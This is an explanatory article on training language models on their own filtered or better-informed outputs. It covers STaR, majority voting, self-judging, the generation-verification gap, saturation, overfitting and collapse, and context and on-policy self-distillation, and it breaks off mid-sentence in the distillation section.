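# Training a language model repeatedly on its own improved outputs: when gains persist and when overfitting sets in

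## What it means to train a model on its own improved outputs

Self-training is a family of methods for improving a machine-learning model with data that the model itself produced. For a language model, the data are usually its own written answers to questions. Finetuning, or further training of an existing model, then makes similar answers more likely. The method therefore needs a way to obtain *improved outputs*, which are answers better than the ones the model usually gives. Researchers use self-training mostly for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and they often repeat it, with the improved model writing the next batch of training answers.

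Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right on 1,000 maths problems with known final answers. The model writes eight answers to each problem, and a script keeps those whose final answer matches the known one, about 4,800 of the 8,000. The developers finetune the model on these worked answers, which completes one *round*. In the next round, the finetuned model attempts the problems again. Easy problems contribute all eight answers to the training set, a hard problem perhaps one, and a problem the model never solves contributes none. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, ran rounds of this kind on Google's PaLM 2 models and found a significant gain after a single round on 1,000 competition problems.

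The model that supplies the answers is the *teacher*, and the model in training is the *student*. Here they start as the same model, with the same weights (the numbers that training changes).

### What the training step does

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

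p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the *sampling temperature*. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The top token's probability rises to 87% at T = 0.5 and drops to 51% at T = 2. The model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Eight answers to one problem differ because the draws are random, and a higher temperature makes them differ more.

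Finetuning minimises the *negative log-likelihood* of the training answers, which is the sum of −log p over all their tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token. A token with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to this loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Lowering the loss therefore raises the probability of the tokens in the training answers and lowers the probability of other tokens. The loss doesn't depend on whether an answer is right, so correctness affects training only through the choice of which answers to include.

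Training on text gives the student one target token per position, but distillation can give it a probability for every possible token. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network to match all the probabilities that a larger one assigned. The relative sizes of these probabilities carry information about how the larger network generalises. For example, an image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of its being a carrot. On handwritten digits, the large network made 67 test errors. A small network made 146 after ordinary training and 74 when it also had to match the large network's probabilities.

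For language models, the corresponding loss at each position is −Σ q(a) log p(a), where q(a) and p(a) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to token a. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) splits this loss into the entropy of the teacher's distribution, which the student cannot change, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the two distributions and is zero exactly when they agree. Training on text the teacher wrote, as in the round above, is a coarser form of distillation. That round is also *off-policy*, because the answers come from the model as it stood before training. In *on-policy* distillation, the current student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities at each position.

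### Where a gain can come from

If teacher and student are the same model with the same prompt, the divergence between them is zero before training begins. The gradient on each score is proportional to the student's probability minus the teacher's, so it is also zero. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, noted that the training signal would vanish in this case. Training on sampled text has the same problem. If the model samples at its ordinary temperature and keeps every output, the updates cancel out on average, leaving only noise.

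Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) state the objection more generally in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that no form of self-training can create information that was not already in the model. For the student to improve, something has to make the teacher's outputs usefully different from what the student produces unaided. There are broadly three ways to do this.

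Selection is one way to improve the outputs. In the example, the known answers add outside information by showing whether each attempt is right. If the model solves a problem once in six tries, only the correct try is kept, and finetuning makes the model more likely to answer that way. Selection can also work without outside information. Huang and colleagues start from the observation that models are often better at judging answers than at writing them. They treat this as "hidden knowledge", meaning that the model can recognise a good answer but would need many attempts to produce one, and training lets it do so in fewer.

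*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that one version of Codex, OpenAI's early code model, solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each. Choosing among 100 attempts by the model's own average log-probability raised this to 44.5%, while choosing by unit tests raised it to 77.5%. Using the model's probabilities as a judge therefore helped somewhat, but far less than using real tests. A later measure, the generation-verification gap, measures how much a given judge adds.

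Another way is to give the teacher information that the student lacks. The teacher can be a copy of the student with a reference solution or an error message in its prompt. In the usual arrangement, described by Song and Zheng, the student writes an attempt, the better-informed copy assigns next-token probabilities along it, and the student trains to match them without the extra text. Because the prompts differ, the divergence is no longer zero, even if the weights are identical. Researchers disagree about how much reasoning this teaches. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) re-examined two leading methods on code, science, tool use and maths. They found that the reported gains did not consistently carry over to unseen problems, and attributed the gains largely to overfitting or to the transfer of reasoning behaviour the model already had.

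The last way is to sample differently, which reshapes the output distribution without a filter or extra information. Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple did this in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026). They sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, changing the temperature and cutting off improbable tokens, and finetuned on the solutions without checking them. This raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a coding benchmark from 42.4% to 55.3%. Adjusting the original model's temperature never raised its score above 43.5%, so finetuning changed something that sampling settings alone could not.

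### pass@1 and pass@k

Percentages like these are usually *pass@1*, the chance that one sampled answer is correct, averaged over problems. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen and colleagues give three example problems that a 12-billion-parameter Codex solved with a probability p of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which is nearly 100% for the easiest problem, 84% for the middle one and 5% for the hardest. With a hundred attempts, the chance of solving the hardest problem rises to 39%.

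In practice p is unknown, and putting an estimate of it into that formula gives a result that is too low on average. Chen and colleagues instead draw n samples per problem (200 in their case), count the c correct ones and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all wrong.

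Comparing pass@1 with pass@8 shows whether a model still varies its answers. A model that solves every problem half the time and one that always solves the same half of the problems both have a pass@1 of 50%, but at pass@8 the first reaches 99.6% and the second stays at 50%. Training that only sharpens a model, making its likeliest answers even likelier, tends to raise pass@1 and leave pass@8 flat or lower. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), which trains a model on its own revisions, therefore treats a substantial rise in pass@8 as evidence of more than sharpening. The results also depend on sampling temperature. For one small Codex model the best setting was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, so a fair comparison has to tune the temperature of the untrained model as well. Zhang and colleagues did so, and on hard problems their trained 30-billion-parameter model still led by 19.4 points at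 pass@5.

### Saturation, overfitting and collapse

Repeated rounds can stop helping for different reasons. *Saturation* means the teacher's outputs are no longer better than the student's. *Overfitting* means results on the training problems keep rising while results on unseen problems stall or fall. Every round in the example reuses the same 1,000 problems, so a student can learn to reproduce their solutions without getting better at maths. *Collapse* means outputs lose variety and quality over rounds of training on unselected model text.

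Invented numbers for four rounds, in per cent, make the differences visible. Accuracy here is pass@1.

| Run | Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Training accuracy | 60 | 68 | 71 | 72 | 72 |
| | Test accuracy | 50 | 56 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| | Test pass@8 | 78 | 81 | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| Overfitting | Training accuracy | 60 | 70 | 79 | 87 | 93 |
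| | Test accuracy | 50 | 56 | 57 | 55 | 53 |
| | Test pass@8 | 78 | 80 | 79 | 76 | 73 |
| Collapse | Training accuracy | 60 | 59 | 55 | 48 | 40 |
| | Test accuracy | 50 | 49 | 46 | 40 | 33 |
| | Test pass@8 | 78 | 72 | 63 | 51 | 40 |

When a run saturates, all the measures level off together. When it overfits, the gap between training and test accuracy widens, from 10 points at the start to 40 by round 4. When it collapses, accuracy falls even on the training problems, and pass@8 falls towards pass@1 because the eight attempts are nearly identical. At round 2, the saturated and overfitted runs are hard to tell apart by test accuracy alone.

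Collapse has the most developed theory. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov et al. (2024) distinguish an early stage, in which the model loses rare kinds of output, from a late stage, in which its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary much less. In their simplest case, the cause is finite sampling. An event with a probability below 1 in M appears on average less than once in M samples, and once a generation of training data has missed it, later generations cannot recover it.

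They also finetuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on text from the one before. Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds real text, so lower is better. Perplexity was 34 after training on real text, and training on generated text raised it by 20 to 28 points. The damage was minor when a random 10% of the original data was retained. The team generated text with beam search, which favours probable continuations, so that choice may explain some of the lost variety.

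Researchers define "collapse" in different ways. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) distinguishes work that defines it as a drastic loss of performance from work that defines it as shrinking diversity. The two need not occur together, which is a reason to measure both.

Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, ran a real experiment close to the invented one. A 4-billion-parameter model was trained for five rounds on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, under several rules for which answers to keep. Test accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

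| Rule | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one random answer per problem | 80.5 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 78.1 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| Keep answers with the right result | 80.5 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 86.6 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Keep answers that also pass checks on the reasoning | 80.5 | 84.2 | 86.7 | 88.2 | 89.5 | 91.0 |

The unfiltered run gained 1.6 points in round 1 but ended below its starting point, so one good round is weak evidence that later rounds are safe. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports a similar pattern over ten generations with two 7-billion-parameter models. Under unfiltered self-training, the compositionality of the text, roughly how systematically it builds meanings out of parts, first rose and then fell. Filtering by success at a task sustained compositionality, but random filtering did not.

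The middle row is harder to classify. Zhang attributes the plateau to "lucky guesses", correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, which an answer check doesn't catch. But a plateau with a slight dip is also consistent with mild overfitting, and test accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

### Earlier forms of the idea

In pseudo-labelling, an older technique, a classifier labels unlabelled examples and then trains on them. Xie and colleagues' Noisy Student did this at scale. A teacher trained on labelled photographs labelled images from a pool of 300 million, and a student of equal or larger size trained on both sets. Noise made the student's task different from the teacher's, since the teacher labelled clean images and the student had to reproduce those labels from distorted ones, with parts of its network randomly switched off. Three rounds reached 87.6%, 88.1% and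 88.4% accuracy, though the last also used more unlabelled images per batch. In *Born-Again Neural Networks* (2018), Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues gave students the same design as their teachers and started them from new random weights. On a 100-class image task, one network's error fell from 17.16% to 16.26%, 16.30% and 15.5% over three generations. Another network got worse in its third generation, and the team concluded that the gains saturate. Averaging the generations' predictions brought further gains, but *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) found, on a smaller image task, that averaging independently trained models works better.

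*Expert iteration* is closer to how language models are trained now. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) trained a network to play the board game Hex by imitating a slow search that simulated 10,000 games per move. The trained network then guided the next search, and the guided search beat the unguided one in 97% of games. They point out that the gap between network and search limits how much the network can gain in a round. For language models, sampling many answers and checking them replaced the search. In 2022, the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) of Zelikman and colleagues trained on reasoning that had led to correct answers, and J. Huang and colleagues replaced the known answers with a majority vote among the model's own answers. Singh and colleagues extended repeated rounds of such training to larger models in 2023, and by 2026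 a growing body of work had the model learn from a better-informed copy of itself.

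## Filtering the model's answers, and measuring what filtering can add

Filtering selects which of the model's answers enter the training set. The strongest filters check answers against something outside the model, such as a known result or a unit test. A trained critic reflects human judgements indirectly. Majority votes and self-assessments are weaker because they use only what the model has already learned. All of these filters accept some wrong answers, which then become training data.

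### Known answers and unit tests

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave filtering by known answers its standard form. The team started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and a large set of questions with answers but no worked solutions. With about ten worked examples in its prompt, the model wrote step-by-step reasoning and a final answer for each question. The team then ran rounds of filtering and finetuning until accuracy levelled off.

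The rounds stop helping once the model stops solving new questions, so the team added a step called *rationalization*. For each question the model failed, they put the right answer in the prompt as a hint and had the model write reasoning to reach it. If the reasoning reached the right answer, they added it to the training set without the hint, as if the model had found it unaided.

The benefit varied by task. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option multiple-choice questions, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in its prompt and 60.0% after finetuning on the answers alone. STaR reached 68.8% without rationalization and 72.5% with it, close to the 73.0% of a finetuned GPT-3 about 30 times larger. On the GSM8K maths problems, STaR scored 10.1% without rationalization and 10.7% with it, against 5.8% for finetuning on answers alone. Rationalization covered only 0.5% of the GSM8K training problems,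 so it could have little effect there.

Lucky guesses pass this kind of filter, and with five options a guess is right one time in five. Suppose the model answers a hard question correctly through sound reasoning in 10% of its attempts and guesses in the rest. The filter keeps 28% of the attempts, and almost two thirds of those are lucky guesses. Zelikman and colleagues found that some of the kept answers asserted that the right option had the property the question asked for without explaining why. They call filtering out bad reasoning an open problem for tasks where guesses are often right, such as yes/no questions.

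Sampling at a higher temperature (0.5 or 0.7) led the model to reach more right answers through wrong reasoning, and training on those answers consistently produced worse models. On addition problems, the written working became nonsensical. The model was GPT-J, which was weak. Stronger models reach right answers through sound reasoning more often, so the damage is probably smaller today.

Keeping only right answers may also make a model overconfident. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes STaR as prioritizing accuracy in a way that often worsens calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Poor calibration matters more if the model will later judge its own answers.

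Unit tests serve as the filter for code. A program enters the training set if it gives the expected output on the test inputs, so a wrong program can still get in if no test covers the case it mishandles.

### Trained critics

When there is no answer key, people can label a sample of outputs, and a second model can learn to predict the labels. In *I2D2*, Bhagavatula, Hwang and colleagues (2022) did this for short statements of common knowledge, such as "birds can fly". GPT-2 XL, a small model even then, wrote about 16 million candidate statements under rules that kept them short and plain. Crowdworkers labelled about 12,000 statements as valid or not, and a classifier built on the language model RoBERTa learned from those labels. The researchers then trained GPT-2 XL on the statements the classifier accepted.

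The share of valid statements before filtering rose from 45% to 58% and then to 62%. The second gain was less than a third of the first. After filtering, over 90% of the statements were valid, compared with 82% for the best result from GPT-3, which has about 100 times as many parameters.

A critic learns from one model's outputs at one point in time. The student's mistakes change as it trains, so the critic may accept kinds of error that were absent from its training data. The I2D2 procedure therefore trains the critic on new samples in every round, which means paying for human labels each time.

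Labels for maths and code are easier to get, because the answer key supplies them. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, describes V-STaR, a successor to STaR that trains a verifier on both right and wrong solutions. With LLaMA2 models, V-STaR improved test accuracy on code and maths benchmarks by 4% to 17%.

### Majority vote

*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (J. Huang et al., 2022) describes a way to filter answers by vote, using training questions without labeled answers. The model writes many chains of reasoning for each question at a temperature above zero, and the most frequent final answer is presumed correct. The method keeps every chain that reaches that answer, rewrites these examples in several prompt and answer formats, and finetunes the model on the result.

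Voting works because right answers to a question tend to match each other and wrong ones tend not to. The filter keeps only the chains that reach the winning answer, so the answers it keeps for any single question are either all right or all wrong. Suppose a model answers a question 40 times and is right 12 times. If the 28 wrong answers are scattered over many values, each appearing only a few times, the right answer wins and the filter keeps the 12 correct chains. But if 16 of the wrong answers match because they share the same slip, that wrong answer wins. The filter then discards all 12 correct chains and trains the model on the 16 wrong ones.

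Voting among a model's sampled answers can raise average accuracy a lot. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that PaLM-540B, a large Google model, scored 56.5% on GSM8K with a single answer and 74.4% with a vote among 40. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which introduced the vote as a way to answer questions rather than to train, found that agreement among the samples correlates with accuracy. A developer can therefore drop the questions on which the samples disagree, but the resulting training set will lean towards easy questions.

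Majority voting fails where a model's errors are systematic. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that, for small models, it hurts on most hard science problems. *Semantic Voting* (2025) points out that voting also needs answers that a program can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. It doesn't work on essays or summaries because two samples rarely have the same wording.

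### The model as its own judge

The model can also read an answer and assess it. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, compared the main ways of asking:

- *One-word verdict*: the prompt asks whether a solution is correct or incorrect, and the score is the probability the model gives to "Correct".
- *Reasoned verdict*: the model first writes a short justification, then gives either a yes/no judgement or a score from 1 to 10.
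- *Tournament*: the model compares answers in pairs, and the winners advance until one remains.

A language model can be used to judge answers to almost any task, but it has the same misconceptions as the model that wrote the answers. In one study, models gave their own answers 10 out of 10 more often than any other score.

A model can also revise an answer instead of choosing among several. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that existing models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback, and that their accuracy can fall after they try. It also cites evidence that models favour their own outputs while refining them. Some researchers therefore train small models specifically to revise, but a developer should still check that a second draft is better than the first.

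### The generation-verification gap

Song and colleagues measure what a filter adds with the *generation-verification gap*, the accuracy of the outputs a verifier keeps minus the accuracy of all outputs. For one prompt, let p be the chance that an answer is right, a the share of right answers the verifier keeps, and b the share of wrong answers it keeps. Then

accuracy of kept answers = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

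gap = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If a model is right 60% of the time, and a verifier keeps 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, then out of 100 answers the verifier keeps 48 right ones and 16 wrong ones. The kept answers are therefore 75% right (48/64), which is 15 points higher than the model's own accuracy.

If the student learns to reproduce the kept answers perfectly, it starts the next round at 75% accuracy. Filtering with the same verifier then raises accuracy to about 86%, a gain of about 11 points. Two more rounds would give 92% and 96%. The verifier doubles the ratio of right to wrong answers each time, from 3:2 to 3:1, 6:1, 12:1 and 24:1, so the gains shrink only because there are fewer errors left to remove.

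A verifier that keeps right and wrong answers equally often has a gap of zero, however strict it is. One that keeps wrong answers more often than right ones has a negative gap, and training on the answers it keeps makes the model worse. With a perfect answer key, b is zero, so all the kept answers are right, and the gap in the example is 40 points.

A model at 99% can gain at most one percentage point, so the team also uses a *relative gap*, which divides the gap on each prompt by how far the model's score on that prompt is from perfect. In the example, this is 15/40, or 37.5%.

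The gain from a round then has a lower bound:

new accuracy − old accuracy ≥ gap − ε

Here ε, the training error, is the largest possible difference between the trained student's accuracy and that of the kept answers. The kept answers are more accurate than the old model by the gap, and the student's accuracy is at most ε below theirs, so the student improves on the old model by at least the gap minus ε. If the gap is 15 points and ε is 4, the improvement is at least 11 points.

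The bound is useful only if ε is estimated well, and ε is unknown before training. The bound also applies only to the population of problems on which both terms are measured. If the student overfits, ε is small on the training problems but large on new ones, even when the verifier is good. The I2D2 results also suggest a large ε. Only 62% of unfiltered statements were valid, compared with over 90% of filtered ones, so filtering with the critic apparently still helped considerably when the rounds ended.

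### What "Mind the Gap" measured

The study dates from late 2024, with a conference version in early 2025, and its models are now old. It remains the most systematic measurement of the gap across model sizes. The team tested models from the Qwen-1.5, Qwen-2, Qwen-2.5, Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Yi-1.5 families, almost always in their base versions, before any training to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.7 and judged each answer once. The gaps on GSM8K, in percentage points, include these:

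| Model | Accuracy (%) | One-word verdict, top fifth kept | Reasoned yes/no verdict | Tournament, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 11.3 | −1.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 53.2 | 7.4 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9 | −5.6 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 74.6 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Llama-2 7B | 11.6 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
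| Llama-2 70B | 48.4 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 5.7 |

Song and colleagues conclude that small models cannot improve themselves, because their gaps are zero or negative under nearly every method. The table supports this for reasoned verdicts, but less clearly for one-word verdicts, which gave gaps of 2 to 3 points even for Llama-2 7B and Qwen-2 0.5B. One-word verdicts are also erratic, with a gap of 7.4 points for the 7B Qwen-1.5 and −5.6 for the 14B. Reasoned verdicts gave a positive gap for every medium and large model. Even the larger gaps are small compared with the 15 points in the worked example.

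With reasoned scores, the relative gap grew with pretraining compute, except in the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5. When one model judged another's answers, a stronger judge widened the gap, while a stronger writer narrowed it because its errors are harder to spot.

Combining the three verdict methods helped a little for Qwen-2 7B. Separately, they had gaps of 4.7, 2.4 and 2.0 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three raised the gap to 5.5. For the 14B Qwen-1.5, adding the other methods did not fix the negative gap of the one-word verdict.

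On 3,610 trivia questions from the Natural Questions dataset, no model had a gap as large as one point, and many gaps were negative, although the largest models answered over 40% correctly. The team thinks this is because a model either learned a fact or didn't, so judging an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. The models gave only one-word verdicts, so this test doesn't show how much reasoning would help them judge.

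The second task was a set of 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. Only a few of the largest models had a large gap, even though checking a finished grid is far easier than solving one. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% and had a gap of 17.0 points, so about 26% of the answers it kept were right. Filtering raised Llama-3.1 70B's accuracy from 1.7% to about 7%. Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 70B had slightly negative gaps, so size alone wasn't enough. The team suggests that pretraining data contains plenty of checked maths but very little checked Sudoku.

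The researchers finetuned Qwen-1.5 models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters over repeated rounds on the GSM8K answers that passed a reasoned yes/no verdict. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size, or after one round with one-word verdicts. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, the gains ended within four rounds. The 7B and 14B models gained more in the first round than their gaps would explain, but the excess came from learning to put the final answer in the required format.

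The models still made many errors when these gaps closed, because models that start between 53% and 75%, with first gaps of 2 to 4 points, cannot get near 100% in a few such rounds. By the formula, the gaps must have closed because the verifier could no longer separate right answers from the remaining wrong ones.

The pass@k results suggest how. For the 7B model, pass@k rose over the rounds when k was small and fell when k was large, so the model became more accurate on a single attempt but lost some right answers it had previously reached only occasionally. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, gives one plausible wrong answer 50% of the time, and gives various other wrong answers 40% of the time. The verifier keeps 40% of the right answers, 80% of the plausible wrong ones and 10% of the others. If the model learns to reproduce the distribution of kept answers exactly,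 then after two rounds the right answer falls from 10% to about 5% of attempts, and pass@8 falls from 57% to 32%.

A control experiment supports this account. When the team filtered answers with true labels, pass@k did not fall at large k, so repeated training on selected answers doesn't by itself destroy variety. When Qwen-1.5 72B judged the 7B model's answers instead, pass@k fell again at large k because the stronger model also accepted some wrong answers.

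### Later tests

Later work also finds that the gains slow down, but not that the gap must vanish. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) models solving and judging as two abilities that drive each other. In this theory, both change more slowly as the gap between them narrows, and the gap may settle above zero. In experiments with small Phi and Llama models, maths accuracy rose during training while the models' uncertainty fell.

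*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compared self-verified training with training on true labels, using open-ended reasoning tasks and logic puzzles of increasing size. Self-verification gave small gains on harder puzzles, and the largest gains came from adding a final round with true labels. Self-verification fell further short on open-ended tasks, where the model had trouble telling plausible but flawed reasoning from correct reasoning. The paper concludes that self-verified training mainly raises a model's confidence in solutions it can already find, which fits the falling pass@k in the 2024 experiments.

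Evidence conflicts on whether bigger models become better judges. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that self-verification does not improve naturally with scale or with stronger generation. In the base models of 2024, however, the relative gap grew with pretraining. The instruction-tuned models of 2024 showed no such trend, which is closer to the 2026 result. The 2026 study also found that training a model to write answers did not improve its judging, while training it to judge also improved its answers, on several benchmarks by about as much as ordinary training. This gives another reason for saturation, since repeated finetuning on answers improves a model's answers but not its ability to judge them.

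The trivia result looks different in newer models. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight open models and found that the models could recognise a fact as true before they could recall it. Recognition also survived later training on unrelated facts better than recall. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 showed a similar difference on real facts. It was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones.

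By the formula, those rates would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%, a gap of 37 points. A developer is unlikely to see a gap nearly that large, because the researchers supplied the incorrect scores. A self-training filter has to reject the model's own errors, which are the scores the model gave the highest probability. Davidson and colleagues did not test selection among a model's own samples, so their result doesn't directly contradict the near-zero gaps of 2024.

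### What to measure before training

Developers can measure the gap before a training run, because it takes sampling but no training. They need problems that resemble the real task, have trusted answers, and will stay out of the training set. The model writes many answers to each problem, and the filter selects among them. Developers then use the trusted answers to calculate what share of the right answers and what share of the wrong ones the filter kept.

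The gap in accuracy between the kept answers and all answers has to be calculated separately for each problem. Suppose a filter keeps 80% of the answers to an easy problem, on which the model is right 90% of the time, and 20% of the answers to a hard one, on which it is right 10% of the time. Pooled, the kept answers are 74% right against 50% for all answers, a gap of 24 points. But that gap appears only because the filter kept more answers to the easy problem. Within each problem it chose at random, so the true gap is zero.

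Measuring a small gap also takes many problems. If the gap varies between problems with a standard deviation of 15 points, 200 problems give a standard error of about 1 point, so a 2-point gap can't be distinguished from zero with much confidence. About 900 problems reduce the standard error to half a point.

Scoring each answer twice, once by the strict format rules and once by a lenient search for the final answer, shows how much of an expected gain comes only from formatting. Reading a few dozen of the kept answers shows roughly how many are right by luck. Measuring the training error ε requires a training run, but one round on part of the data gives a first estimate of how much of the filter's gain the student keeps on new problems.

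The most informative comparison is with a perfect filter, which solves every problem that has at least one right answer among its k samples. Its gap is therefore pass@k minus pass@1. If pass@1 is 50%, pass@32 is 80% and the available filter has a gap of 3 points, a better verifier could add up to 27 more points, and more rounds with the same verifier will recover few of them. If pass@32 is 55% instead, even a perfect filter adds only 5 points, and the teacher needs information that the model doesn't have.

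## Giving the teacher information that the student does not have

If the model almost never solves a problem, filtering its outputs leaves few good ones to train on. Adding text to the teacher's prompt, such as a worked solution, a few examples or an error message, can then produce better outputs. Researchers call text that only the teacher gets *privileged information*.

### Context distillation

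Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, trained a model to behave as if a long prompt were still there after they had removed it. The developer supplies a stream of task inputs, a long prompt template for the teacher, a short one for the student, and a rule for extracting the part of the teacher's output that the student should learn. The teacher, whose weights stay fixed, answers each input under the long prompt. The student then learns to give the extracted answer under the short prompt, which means minimising

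−log P( f(y) | short prompt, x )

averaged over inputs x and teacher outputs y, where P is the student's probability and f is the extraction rule. In practice the team matched token probabilities and not only the sampled text. Storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary took too much memory, so they approximated the teacher's distribution at each position with 100 sampled tokens.

In one experiment, an 11-billion-parameter model had to do ten language tasks without instructions. It scored 9.0 on Rouge-L, a measure of overlap with a reference text, because it couldn't know what the task was. With instructions in its prompt, the same model scored 43.4. After distillation, it scored 34.7 without instructions, using prompts about an eleventh as long.

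Another experiment used eight worked examples of turning English questions into database queries. A 6.7-billion-parameter code model got 28.2% right with the examples in its prompt and 0.3% without them. Context distillation raised accuracy without the examples in the prompt to 27.9%, while finetuning directly on the eight examples raised it to only 18.9%. Direct finetuning trains on just those eight examples, whereas in context distillation the model also writes new practice questions and the teacher applies the examples to all of them.

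The extraction rule can also remove the teacher's reasoning. A small model that wrote out its working solved 93% of addition problems of up to eight digits. Researchers kept only its final answers and trained a student to give them directly. The student's accuracy without any working rose from 0% to 95%. Two ordinary finetuning methods reached 72% and 61% on the same data.

The teacher's score usually limits the student's. When Snell and colleagues added explanations to the teacher's prompt, the student tended to gain more on tasks where the explanations helped the teacher more (a correlation of 0.75 across tasks). A developer can therefore estimate the possible gain before training by comparing the model's scores on held-out problems with and without the extra text, much as the generation-verification gap can be used to estimate the possible gain from filtering.

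Developers can also chain these steps, with each run starting from the last student and adding new text. To test this, Snell and colleagues taught a model to link numbers to four classification tasks, then shuffled the numbers among the tasks and trained it again. The model scored 70% when given the right number for a task and 16% when given a wrong one, so the new links had replaced the old ones. This worked only when every number appeared with inputs from all four tasks. Otherwise the model recognised the task from the input and ignored the number.

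Giving the teacher new text in each run can bring new gains. If the text stays the same, the student absorbs more of its benefit each time, so the teacher's advantage shrinks and the gains level off.

### Finetuning on refinements

The extra text can also be a comment on the model's own work. The model writes a draft, a person or a program points out what is wrong, and the model answers again with the comment in its prompt. Finetuning then teaches it to give the better answer on the first attempt. Scheurer and colleagues did this in 2023 with feedback written by people.

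In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) tested a version for code, with feedback from running the program. Their 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model started at 27.9% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest programming problems. Finetuning on the successful second answers raised this to 42.7% but lowered the average score on four unrelated tests from 43.5 to 41.4. The team's main method used the same kind of feedback but trained on the student's own drafts. This method reached 48.8% on LiveCodeBench, lost 1.1 points on the unrelated tests, and needed half as many generated answers per step.

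### On-policy self-distillation, step by step

Training on the teacher's text has a weakness. The student learns how to continue answers that the teacher began, but at test time it has to continue its own. If it makes a slip that never occurs in the teacher's answers, its training doesn't cover what to do next, and one error can lead to more. On-policy self-distillation avoids this by having the teacher judge text that the student wrote. For one problem with a reference solution, it works as follows:

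1. The student gets the problem alone and writes an answer.
2. The teacher, which is the same model, gets the problem, the reference solution and the student's answer. It computes the probability of every possible next token at each position of that answer.
3. The student computes its own probabilities at the same positions, without the solution.
4. A training step moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, which count as fixed targets.

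The teacher generates no text, so it needs only a single pass through the text. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) call this method On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD) in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*. Their teacher prompt contains the problem and the reference solution, followed by a request to solve the problem in the model's own way. The teacher's targets have to be fixed during training because otherwise the loss could also shrink if the teacher learned to ignore the solution.

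Let x be the problem, s the reference solution and y the student's answer, which is n tokens long. At position t, the student's and the teacher's probabilities for a token a are

pₜ(a) = P(a | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

qₜ(a) = P(a | x, s, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

and the loss is the average mismatch over the answer:

L = (1/n) Σₜ D(qₜ, pₜ)

Two common choices for D are

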